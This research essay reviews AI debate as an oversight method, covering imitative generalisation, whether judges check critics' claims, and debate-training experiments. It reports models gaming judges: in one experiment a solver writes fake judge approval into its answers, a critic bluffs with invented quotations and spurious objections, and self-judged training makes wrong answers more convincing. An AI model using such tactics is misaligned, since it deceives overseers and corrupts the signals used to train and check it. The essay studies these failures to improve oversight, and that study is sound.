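| A husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | 95% | −5.1 | −9.7 |

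The snow rule fits the data better, because white ground is easier to recognise than a wolf-like dog. But its overall natural-log probability is still 2.8 lower, so the other hypothesis is about 16 times as probable.

However, plausibility counts only once, while every photo adds to the fit. Each further photo of the same kind brings the snow rule about 0.04 closer, and with 168 photos it takes the lead. So people's judgement can decide between rules that fit about equally well, but enough biased data will outweigh it. A single photo of a husky on grass cancels the snow rule's advantage from about 110 ordinary photos, because the rule gives the correct label a probability of only 1%.

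Asking a network to explain its answers would be simpler, but its explanation might have nothing to do with how it reached them. Here people label the photos using z alone, so a z that leaves out the useful pattern scores badly. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) uses a similar formula for learning concepts from a few examples. It translates hypotheses in ordinary language into Python code to calculate how well they fit the examples, and trains the prior on human judgements.

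### Debating a stated pattern

In the 2021 AXRP interview, Barnes explained how imitative generalisation might settle the dispute over whether energy or forces work better for physics problems. The method goes through the training data once and stores the lessons in a form people can use, and debaters look them up whenever they disagree. A debate could then end either in a step of reasoning or in "stuff we learned from data says this".

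Suppose a reviewer senses that a software change will fail under heavy use. A search through 1,000 earlier changes finds 50 that kept a database connection open while waiting for an outside service, and 40 of those failed. The reviewer can now argue from this pattern, and the author can dispute the counts or argue that the new change doesn't fit the pattern.

The author can also offer a better pattern. Suppose 38 of the 50 changes had a limit on the number of connections and all 38 failed, while only two of the 12 without a limit failed. If the new change has no limit, its chance of failure falls from 80% to about 17%. The formula can account for a judge's possible worry that the author added the condition just to win. If the author's rule gives a 98% chance of failure with a limit and 17% without one, its score for fitting the 50 cases is about 19 higher than the reviewer's. It would therefore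 win even if people thought it a hundred million times less plausible than the reviewer's rule.

A claim of 40 failures out of 50 is easy to defend only if the records contain them, whereas "I just know this" is equally easy to defend whether or not it is true. If the reviewer made up the numbers, the author can ask the judge to check the records. What a debater can successfully argue now depends on the facts, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's model. This favours the side the data support, which is usually but not always the honest one.

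Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) prove a related result in *Refereed Learning*. A learner has to choose the more accurate of two models without seeing how they work, and finding the true answer for any one case takes an expensive experiment. Two provers offer help, but only one is honest. In the simplest protocol, the learner picks random cases and asks both provers what each model predicts and what the true answer is. If their reports differ, the learner needs to check only one of the differences, however many cases the reports cover, and then relies on the prover who was right about it.

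The two rules for recognising huskies can be treated as two such models. They disagree only about photos of huskies without snow and of other dogs with snow, so an honest debater should direct the judge to such a photo. If the labelled set contains none, someone has to take one.

### When the records can't settle it

Canetti and colleagues' learner can check any case and is given the frequency of each sort of case. Without either advantage, it needs many more labelled cases. To be sure of choosing a model whose error rate is within η of the better model's, it needs at least 1/η labelled cases, or 10,000 if η is one in 10,000. A judge with a fixed set of records can't choose which cases to check, so the same minimum applies.

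A judge can learn how often a common kind of change fails from a small random sample, however large the records are. If 80% of such changes fail, a random sample of 100 will usually contain between 72 and 88 failures, even if there are a trillion changes. But if only one record in a million is relevant, a judge sampling at random would have to read about a million to find one. Somebody therefore has to pick out the relevant records, and a dishonest debater can leave out any that hurt its case. The opponent can correct this only if it can search the same records.

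If only the reviewer has the records, the reviewer can invent the counts and the author can't produce a counterexample. A model's training data creates a milder form of this problem. Neither debater can retrieve the examples, so developers would have to keep the data and make it searchable.

Shared records can also mislead everyone. Suppose two methods each solve 50 out of 100 problems, but people forget to write down half the failures of the first. The records show a success rate of 67% for the first method and 50% for the second. An honest debater who says the methods are equally good will lose to an opponent who cites accurate counts from the incomplete record.

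A liar can also look for a pattern that fits by accident. Suppose 80% of the earlier changes that resemble a new one failed, and the liar wants to show that the new change is safe. The liar needs an extra condition, such as having been finished on a Tuesday, that the new change meets and that, among the similar earlier changes, only successful ones meet. If three of those earlier changes meet an irrelevant condition, there is a 0.8% chance that all three succeeded. After trying 100 separate conditions of this kind, the liar has about a 55% chance of finding at least one that works.

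People would probably reject the Tuesday rule, but the liar can choose the most sensible-sounding condition that fits. A better safeguard is to test each rule on records the debaters hadn't seen when they wrote it, because an accidental pattern would hold in those records only by chance.

### Plausible patterns often fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that explanations in ordinary language are particularly prone to false positives, because many plausible stories can fit any behaviour after the fact. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) suggests how common such failures are. A language model queried eight clinical prediction models, without seeing how they worked, and proposed 601 relationships that weren't on a list of established ones. Only 11% held up in a separate dataset, compared with 6% of randomly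 chosen pairs. A conventional statistical scan proposed 101 relationships, and 28% held up.

The language model's confidence was not much help in picking out the relationships that held up. Given one that held up and one that didn't, the model had been more confident in the right one 66% of the time. The average squared difference between its stated probabilities and the outcomes was 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving a probability of 50% every time.

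How good a hypothesis sounds can be a poor guide to its usefulness. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether written hypotheses about how a model's behaviour changed during training helped an observer tell early behaviour from late behaviour. Hypotheses from a language model's summaries received higher ratings than those from two other sources but did worst on the test, with 21% passing.

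*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses a similar standard for hypotheses about how two models differ. An independent judge must be able to use the hypothesis to tell which model wrote answers that weren't used to produce it. Even a hypothesis that passes may mix differences in tone, style and content, so it can predict well without isolating the difference that matters. In a debate, a rule that mixes features in this way could fit every past record and still fail on a new case where those features no longer occur together.

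### How much accuracy survives?

Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, had a language model write rules for eight prediction tasks, such as predicting whether a customer would leave a company. In each round, the model saw up to 100 labelled examples, chosen mostly from those the earlier rules handled badly, and wrote one more rule as a short piece of code. The median number of rules in a set ranged from 4.5 to 13.5, depending on the version of the method and the amount of data, so a judge could read the whole set.

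With 1,200 training examples, these rules got 22.5% of new cases wrong on average. A conventional rule-finding program that also worked from samples of 100 got 23.4% wrong. When the conventional program could use all the training data, the language model did better only with up to about 500 training examples, unless the model also received statistics calculated from the full data. Showing the model more examples at once didn't help.

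The language model's advantage came partly from what it had already learned. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of features and categories with meaningless labels, the error rate rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. In imitative generalisation, the sense of what is plausible comes from a human prior, but here it comes from the model's background knowledge. Kumar and colleagues mainly compared their rules with other readable rules, so these figures don't show how much accuracy people would lose by giving up an unreadable network.

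Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, made something closer to that comparison. They trained a language model on three tasks with reinforcement learning, which stores what the model learns in its weights. They also searched for written instructions that would earn the same rewards without changing the weights. One model tried the tasks while another read the results and rewrote the instructions. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions fully matched reinforcement learning.

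The instructions did make some learned patterns much easier to see. In one task, a deliberately flawed reward favoured agreeing with users' delusions only if the users trusted AI uncritically. One set of instructions told the model to look through a user's history for signs of blind trust, then confirm the user's suspicion if it found them and debunk it if it didn't. The models trained by reinforcement learning rarely explained in their written reasoning why they treated users differently.

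Like the snow rule, these instructions earn a high score but look wrong to a reader. Biddulph and Carroll had another model delete the objectionable parts. The models then scored lower on the flawed reward but did better by the standard the researchers cared about. A commenter on Biddulph's post *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* saw big similarities to imitative generalisation and said they knew of no experiments on that proposal.

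In another of their experiments, the model writing the instructions also saw answers from a network already trained by reinforcement learning, which helped it find better instructions. Adding that network's written reasoning never improved the reward significantly. Another model may therefore be able to extract a debater's hunch from its answers, even if the debater can't explain it.

But a text can leave out anything its reader would do anyway. In an early version of one task, the model rarely criticised its own work, whatever its instructions, so instructions could earn rewards for overconfidence without mentioning it. Similarly, people might predict well with a written rule partly because of a bias they all share. That bias would never appear in the rule, and neither debater could point to it.

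### What may not fit into words

Christiano admits that a person working from a few pages of notes wouldn't predict as well as one who had spent years practising on the data. Much human intuition comes from such practice, so short notes would probably lose some of what makes a hunch valuable. Searching through texts may also be harder than training a network directly. *Notes on Learning the Prior* calls it an understatement to say that some details still needed working out.

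A longer z could contain more, and people wouldn't have to read all of it. Christiano imagines a library of facts and rules of thumb. Two AI systems would debate what to predict about a new case, assuming everything in the library is true, and each would quote the few passages that helped its side.

Someone still has to judge whether the library is plausible, which can bring back the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose a liar's library has a million statements, and its answer to a new question depends on a false one. The honest debater may be sure that the answer is wrong without knowing which statement is false. The false statement would lower the library's score if it made the library fit known cases worse. But if it affects only new questions, only the judgement of plausibility can catch it.

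In later comments on *Learning the prior*, Christiano says he has moved away from the idea of such huge texts, partly because of obfuscated arguments. He expects z to be about as large as the network's own weights, and suspects it would have to look a lot like those weights.

The formula also allows a z that explains nothing. In the husky example, a third hypothesis could be "use whatever label this neural network gives". If the network gives each correct label a probability of 99.9%, this hypothesis beats the description of a wolf-like dog unless people give it a prior below about 1 in 15,000. Barnes raised this problem on AXRP and said people would need a prior against simply trusting the network. A debater who relies on such a hypothesis is still making an unargued claim.

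Barnes suggests a compromise in which z is a network with written labels on its parts, such as a label saying that a certain neuron detects dogs' ears. People could leave the detailed image processing to the network and check how the parts fit together. If someone labels an aeroplane detector as an ear detector, people who rely on that label will give wrong answers on photos whose correct answers are known. A snow detector labelled "husky" would pass that test, but a person could notice that it ignores ears, tails and fur.

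There is some evidence that people can learn from a network in this way. OpenAI's Microscope, a collection of images showing what the parts of several vision networks respond to, taught its creators a lot about telling dog breeds apart. But people already know what ears and fur look like, and Barnes is much less sure how anyone could help a person understand instructions about protein folding. Barnes told Filan that a person reading a text version of everything learned by AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, would have "no idea of what's going on". For knowledge of this kind, researchers including Christiano have explored formal heuristic arguments, which a computer could use to evaluate an explanation of a network's behaviour even if no person could read it.

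## Do judges check claims or take debaters at their word?

In the hundred made-up questions, a rule that let arguments beat assertions protected the honest side completely. For this rule to work, the judge has to tell arguments from assertions and look at what the arguments say. Some AI judges do this, but others don't, even when following three lines of code would settle the matter.

Early experiments avoided this problem by checking some claims for the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), models debated questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text exactly. The judge could rely on the wording of a marked quotation without trusting the debater, as with the revealed pixel in the 2018 game. In most of the later experiments described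 here, the judge sees the whole problem and must check the claims itself.

### Believing a critic or checking it

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked most closely at what judges do with a debater's claims. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model solves a problem, and a second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees with the solution. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The critic can win by agreeing with a correct solution. For comparison, the researchers also ran consultancy, in which the first model defends its solution to the judge without a critic.

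They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions and is 100 for a perfect judge. They also had Claude Opus read judges' verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the code on an input. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done such checking.

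| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
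| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings but had no clear effect in the last two. Judges in the last two pairings checked claims less often once a critic had spoken. They checked even less when they saw only the critic's opening statement, doing so in 16% and 25% of correct verdicts. Elasky and colleagues say these judges treated criticism as testimony to summarise.

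In one gpt-oss debate, the program should have printed 1 when its input was 0, but it printed 4. The critic correctly said the program failed on that input but misreported the output. The judge wrote out a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, though the program contained no such rule. The judge dismissed the criticism and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

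The larger Qwen judge, by contrast, tested a similar objection itself. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of n nodes, whose subtree sizes added up to a given number. The critic pointed out that this sum is always at least 2n − 1, whereas the program rejected only sums below n. The judge made up a test that neither debater had run, with three nodes and a required sum of 3. It found that the sum would be 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and rejected the program. Without the critic, the same judge had tried only the problem's own examples and one trivial case, and had accepted the program.

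Both critics made a claim that the judge could check in a minute, so the difference came from the judge. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold: the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters.

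The scores don't prove that checking produced the gains, either, because judges could have scored about as well by copying the critic's opinion. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw a critic scored within three points of the critic itself. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, so copying it would have made little difference.

Judges might therefore have done about as well by believing the critic as by checking its claims, but only because these critics were mostly sincere. Nobody had trained them to win, and they objected to a correct solution in fewer than 2% of debates on the puzzles and in 3% to 11% on the programming problems. Training critics to win could make such objections far more common.

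Even judges who check a solution can test it against the wrong thing. When judges accepted a wrong puzzle solution, in 89% to 100% of cases they had adopted the proposer's idea of the rule and tested the answer against that, without testing the rule against the puzzle. The critic helped mainly by preventing such mistakes. In the three successful pairings, the share of cases in which the judge accepted a wrong solution fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected few additional correct solutions.

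More argument from the proposer's side was no substitute for a critic. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant to defend its own solution didn't close the gap with debate. Rebuttals after the critic's opening changed few verdicts in the successful pairings. But replacing the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model cut debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger model could assess solutions well without a critic.

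### Errors that grow more convincing

The debaters in those experiments had not trained against their judges. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied what such training does when there is no opponent. A small Qwen model answered school mathematics questions, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and then trained to produce more answers like the ones it had accepted. Zhou restricted the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, so that training had many wrong answers it could make more convincing.

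After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while the share of answers that were correct stayed at about 20%. The judge accepted 91% of the wrong answers, up from 65%.

Training can quickly make a judge's acceptance almost useless as evidence that an answer is correct. At the start, this judge accepted about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. After training, the ratio was below 1.1. The wrong answers also fooled other models. Zhou asked three models from different developers to judge them and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training, compared with 44% before.

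A judge told to work out the answer for itself and reject anything doubtful still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the same model had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one on offer, it accepted only about 1%, even though it could see the offered answer in both cases. Apparently, a judge told to check an answer can still let that answer shape its own supposedly independent solution.

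Having the judge write its own answer first works if the judge can solve the problem, and this one solved 93% of the questions on its own. Zhou proves that if the judge's answer is independent and the judge accepts only exact matches, it can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes itself. This guarantee helps little when the judge is usually wrong. In a separate programming experiment, writing a solution first made the weakest judge slightly worse. So this method can stop a liar from relying on "I just know this" only when the judge can answer the question itself.

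### Training with an opponent

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether an opponent prevents this kind of exploitation. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians. This model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who wrote a short critique of it. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not trained. It voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

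| Training method | Highest accuracy reached on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice and the judge, no opponent | 72.6% |
| Alice, Bob and the judge | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. More usefully, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob, whereas without him it fell as training went on, even though the judge's approval kept rising. Developers who don't have the correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method that doesn't require them to stop training at the right moment.

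Without an opponent, Alice learned to replace arguments with assertions. She used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. She also wrote fake approval from the judge or the absent Bob into her solutions, and about 90% of them contained it by the time training was 30% complete. The judge accepted claims that Alice hadn't justified, and its written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. This is direct evidence that training favours unsupported claims when the judge rewards them.

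One of these solutions was to a problem about a secretary who receives letters 1 to 9 in order during the day. Each new letter goes on top of a pile, and the secretary types the top one when there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many different orders might the secretary type the remaining letters? Alice assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and be the first one typed after lunch. She then only had to consider which of letters 1 to 7 remained, which gave 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive in the afternoon after some of the others had been typed. Counting these possibilities gives 704. Alice gave no reason for her assumption, though her solution included the words "Judge: Good logic". The real judge wrote that she "correctly states" the assumption, and gave her the win.

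When Bob took part, one of his main strategies was to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, and the judge found this convincing. An opponent can therefore make it risky to assert claims without arguing for them, at least when a better solution would have included the missing argument.

Bob's objections were sometimes bare assertions too. In one debate, Alice's answer relied on a particular value for a sum, and Bob said that with this value an equation would have only one real solution, when the problem needed three. He gave no argument for this and didn't need one, because the judge worked out that the equation could have three real solutions only if they were all equal, which would make the sum 3 rather than Alice's value of about 3.62.

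Bob also learned to bluff. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely did, and he sometimes attacked harmless ambiguities in the wording of a problem. The normal judge could recognize some of these bluffs. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Against this judge, Bob relied mainly on bluffs, such as making up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accusing her of misreading the problem. These easily swayed the judge.

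Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more accurate, and her own accuracy nearly reached its level with the normal judge. A reply did not help in this way when the judge was normal. A right of reply therefore seems most useful when the judge is least able to check claims itself. However, Alice also learned to use capital letters and accusations in her replies.

The researchers also had to limit Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, he wrote at great length and won almost every debate. The limits worked, but they leave an honest critic less room to explain a subtle mistake, so more of the honest side's claims may go unargued.

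In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob's honesty matters less than it seems, because developers keep only Alice's first answer after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hope Bob will act like a defence lawyer, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty, so debate can be working as intended even when Bob lies. But they admit that Bob fell short of this ideal, and that accuracy collapsed in early runs where his output had no length limit.

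Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment that trained a Qwen model by debate on easier mathematics problems. The proposer's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree at first and then condemn the solution in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer may have kept improving because a judge that rejects most solutions can still reject better ones slightly less often.

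Another of Kenton and colleagues' experiments bears more closely on knowledge that a debater can't explain. They trained Bob on Alice's solutions using the correct answers. He learned to say whether a solution was right, and did it well, but he improved slowly when his reward depended on bringing the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to persuade. Being able to recognise the truth didn't readily enable Bob to convince the judge. These were mathematical mistakes, for which a convincing demonstration must exist, and the problem could easily be worse where none does.

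### Do more rounds or better critics help?

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, investigated which parts of a debate matter by imitating training with a method that takes less compute. For each of 28 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. The researchers then favoured whatever the judge scored highest for each side, which is called best-of-n selection. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, gave a one-word verdict, so it could not write out any checks of the debaters' claims.

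An extra round can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the task. On the programming tasks, choosing the solutions this judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a reply improved accuracy further. On the ARC puzzles, the judge's favourites were already more accurate than average, and a reply helped there too. On tasks that required formal proofs, a critic helped but a reply lowered accuracy.

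Choosing the most effective critiques made no clear difference to the accuracy of the solutions. Most of the benefit came from having an ordinary critic at all, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that critics who didn't train alongside Alice helped little or not at all. The two results may differ because best-of-n selection works on one question at a time, so it can't find a trick that works on every question, such as Alice's fake verdicts. A critic may need training to keep up with such tricks. Arcadia Alignment also warns that its estimates were too noisy to detect small gains from better critics.

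In the same study, the debaters had no private space to think, so a critic would often announce several flaws and withdraw them before reaching a real one. By then, the researchers say, the judge was very suspicious. A critic who relies on hunches could lose credibility the same way, provided the false alarms come to light during the debate.

### How much harm do a few wrong verdicts do?

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a judge who is fooled only occasionally can be far from good enough for training. Most earlier theory is about who wins when the debaters already know how the judge decides. In this model, they have to learn it. In each round they receive a question, propose yes or no as the answer, hold a debate and hear the verdict, but nobody tells them the correct answer.

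If every verdict follows the judge's true standards, the lowest limit on wrong answers that a learner can guarantee without making random choices is some number d. Lechner and colleagues prove that if the verdict departs from those standards in k rounds, then for every d there are problems on which any learner gives on the order of k × d wrong answers. They also give a strategy that makes random choices and never averages more than 16 × k × d wrong answers.

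A learner that hears the correct answer after each guess does much better. If k of those answers are false, its mistakes can stay close to k in the long run, so false answers in 1% of rounds lead to an error rate of about 1%. In the debate model, if d is 20, a 1% error rate in verdicts could lead to wrong answers on the order of 20% of the time. The theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, so the true rate could be some way above or below this.

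One of the paper's examples helps show how mistakes multiply. Suppose the correct answer is the same for every question, but the debaters don't know whether it is yes or no. Each debate has one argument and one reply, with two options for each, so there are four possible exchanges. For each question, one of the four leads even a reliable judge to the wrong answer, and the debaters don't know which. If they choose at random, the verdict is right three times in four, and they soon learn the answer. The paper proves that they can expect fewer than nine mistakes, however many debates they hold.

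Now suppose that in a random third of the rounds the judge gives the wrong verdict. The verdict is then right only ⅔ × ¾ = ½ of the time, so the debaters learn nothing from it. Over 300 new questions, the judge departs from its standards about 100 times, and the debaters give about 150 wrong answers. The other 200 or so verdicts, where the judge follows its standards, don't help the debaters because they can't tell which ones those are.

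The theorem shows that such problems exist, but not that ordinary training tasks are among them. It also allows the wrong verdicts to fall wherever they do the most harm, and it assumes that the debaters cooperate to find the truth. Debaters who oppose each other may do worse. In another of the paper's examples, they can get half of all questions wrong, while cooperating debaters get at most one wrong.

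The assumption about where the errors fall is more plausible than it sounds if the judge believes unsupported claims. A dishonest debater chooses where to make such claims, so the errors don't fall at random. The number of errors can also grow during training, as it did in Zhou's experiment.

### Has anyone tested a rule for intuitive claims?

Apparently, no published experiment has changed only the rule on unargued claims and measured the effect. Researchers do write such rules into their instructions. For example, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gave debaters a scoring list that included deductions for "unsupported claims or misrepresented evidence".

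Kenton and colleagues partly banned unproven claims. Their judge could accept well-known facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree without proof, but had to mark a solution wrong if it cited an advanced result without proving it. The instructions warned that Alice might cite results that didn't exist. The judge had this rule whether or not Bob was there to oppose Alice, so comparing the two versions can't show the rule's effect. When Alice had no opponent, the judge still accepted other kinds of unjustified claims.

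The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Elasky and colleagues, who removed four instructions from their judge's prompt: to trace an example itself, to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to demand a specific failing input before calling a solution wrong, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. The 35B Qwen judge's score in debates barely changed, from 83.3 to 84.7, but its score in consultancy rose from 69.2 to 77.4. The gpt-oss judge's score in debates fell from 78.7 to 73.2, partly because more of its verdicts came in a format that the researchers' software couldn't read.

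The researchers tried this because the strict instructions seemed to make the Qwen judge invent faults. In one debate, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the judge overruled them, describing a bug that a line of the program specifically prevented. So demanding proof can lead a judge to make up its own. But the four passages told the judge how to check solutions, not what to do with a claim it can't check. The researchers also removed all four together, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

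The tasks limit what these experiments can show about intuitive claims. Each problem had an answer that a program or an answer key could confirm, and a wrong solution usually had a fault that someone could demonstrate. The experiments therefore cover only cases like the 70 of the hundred questions where an argument exists. The results for those cases are fairly encouraging, because a capable judge with a critic usually notices a missing argument, though a weak judge, or one without a critic, often doesn't.

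They reveal much less about the other 30 questions, where even a careful judge has nothing to check. The closest comparison is the judge that Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened, which fell for bluffs. In the physics debates of 2019 and 2020, some people sensed a mistake but couldn't find it, though nobody compared different rules for using that sense.

A direct test would need questions whose answers the researchers already know. The debaters would have to be able to recognise the right answer but not argue for it, for example when asked which of several similar programs failed in practice. The test would also have to train separate debaters under each rule, so that they had a chance to learn to exploit it.
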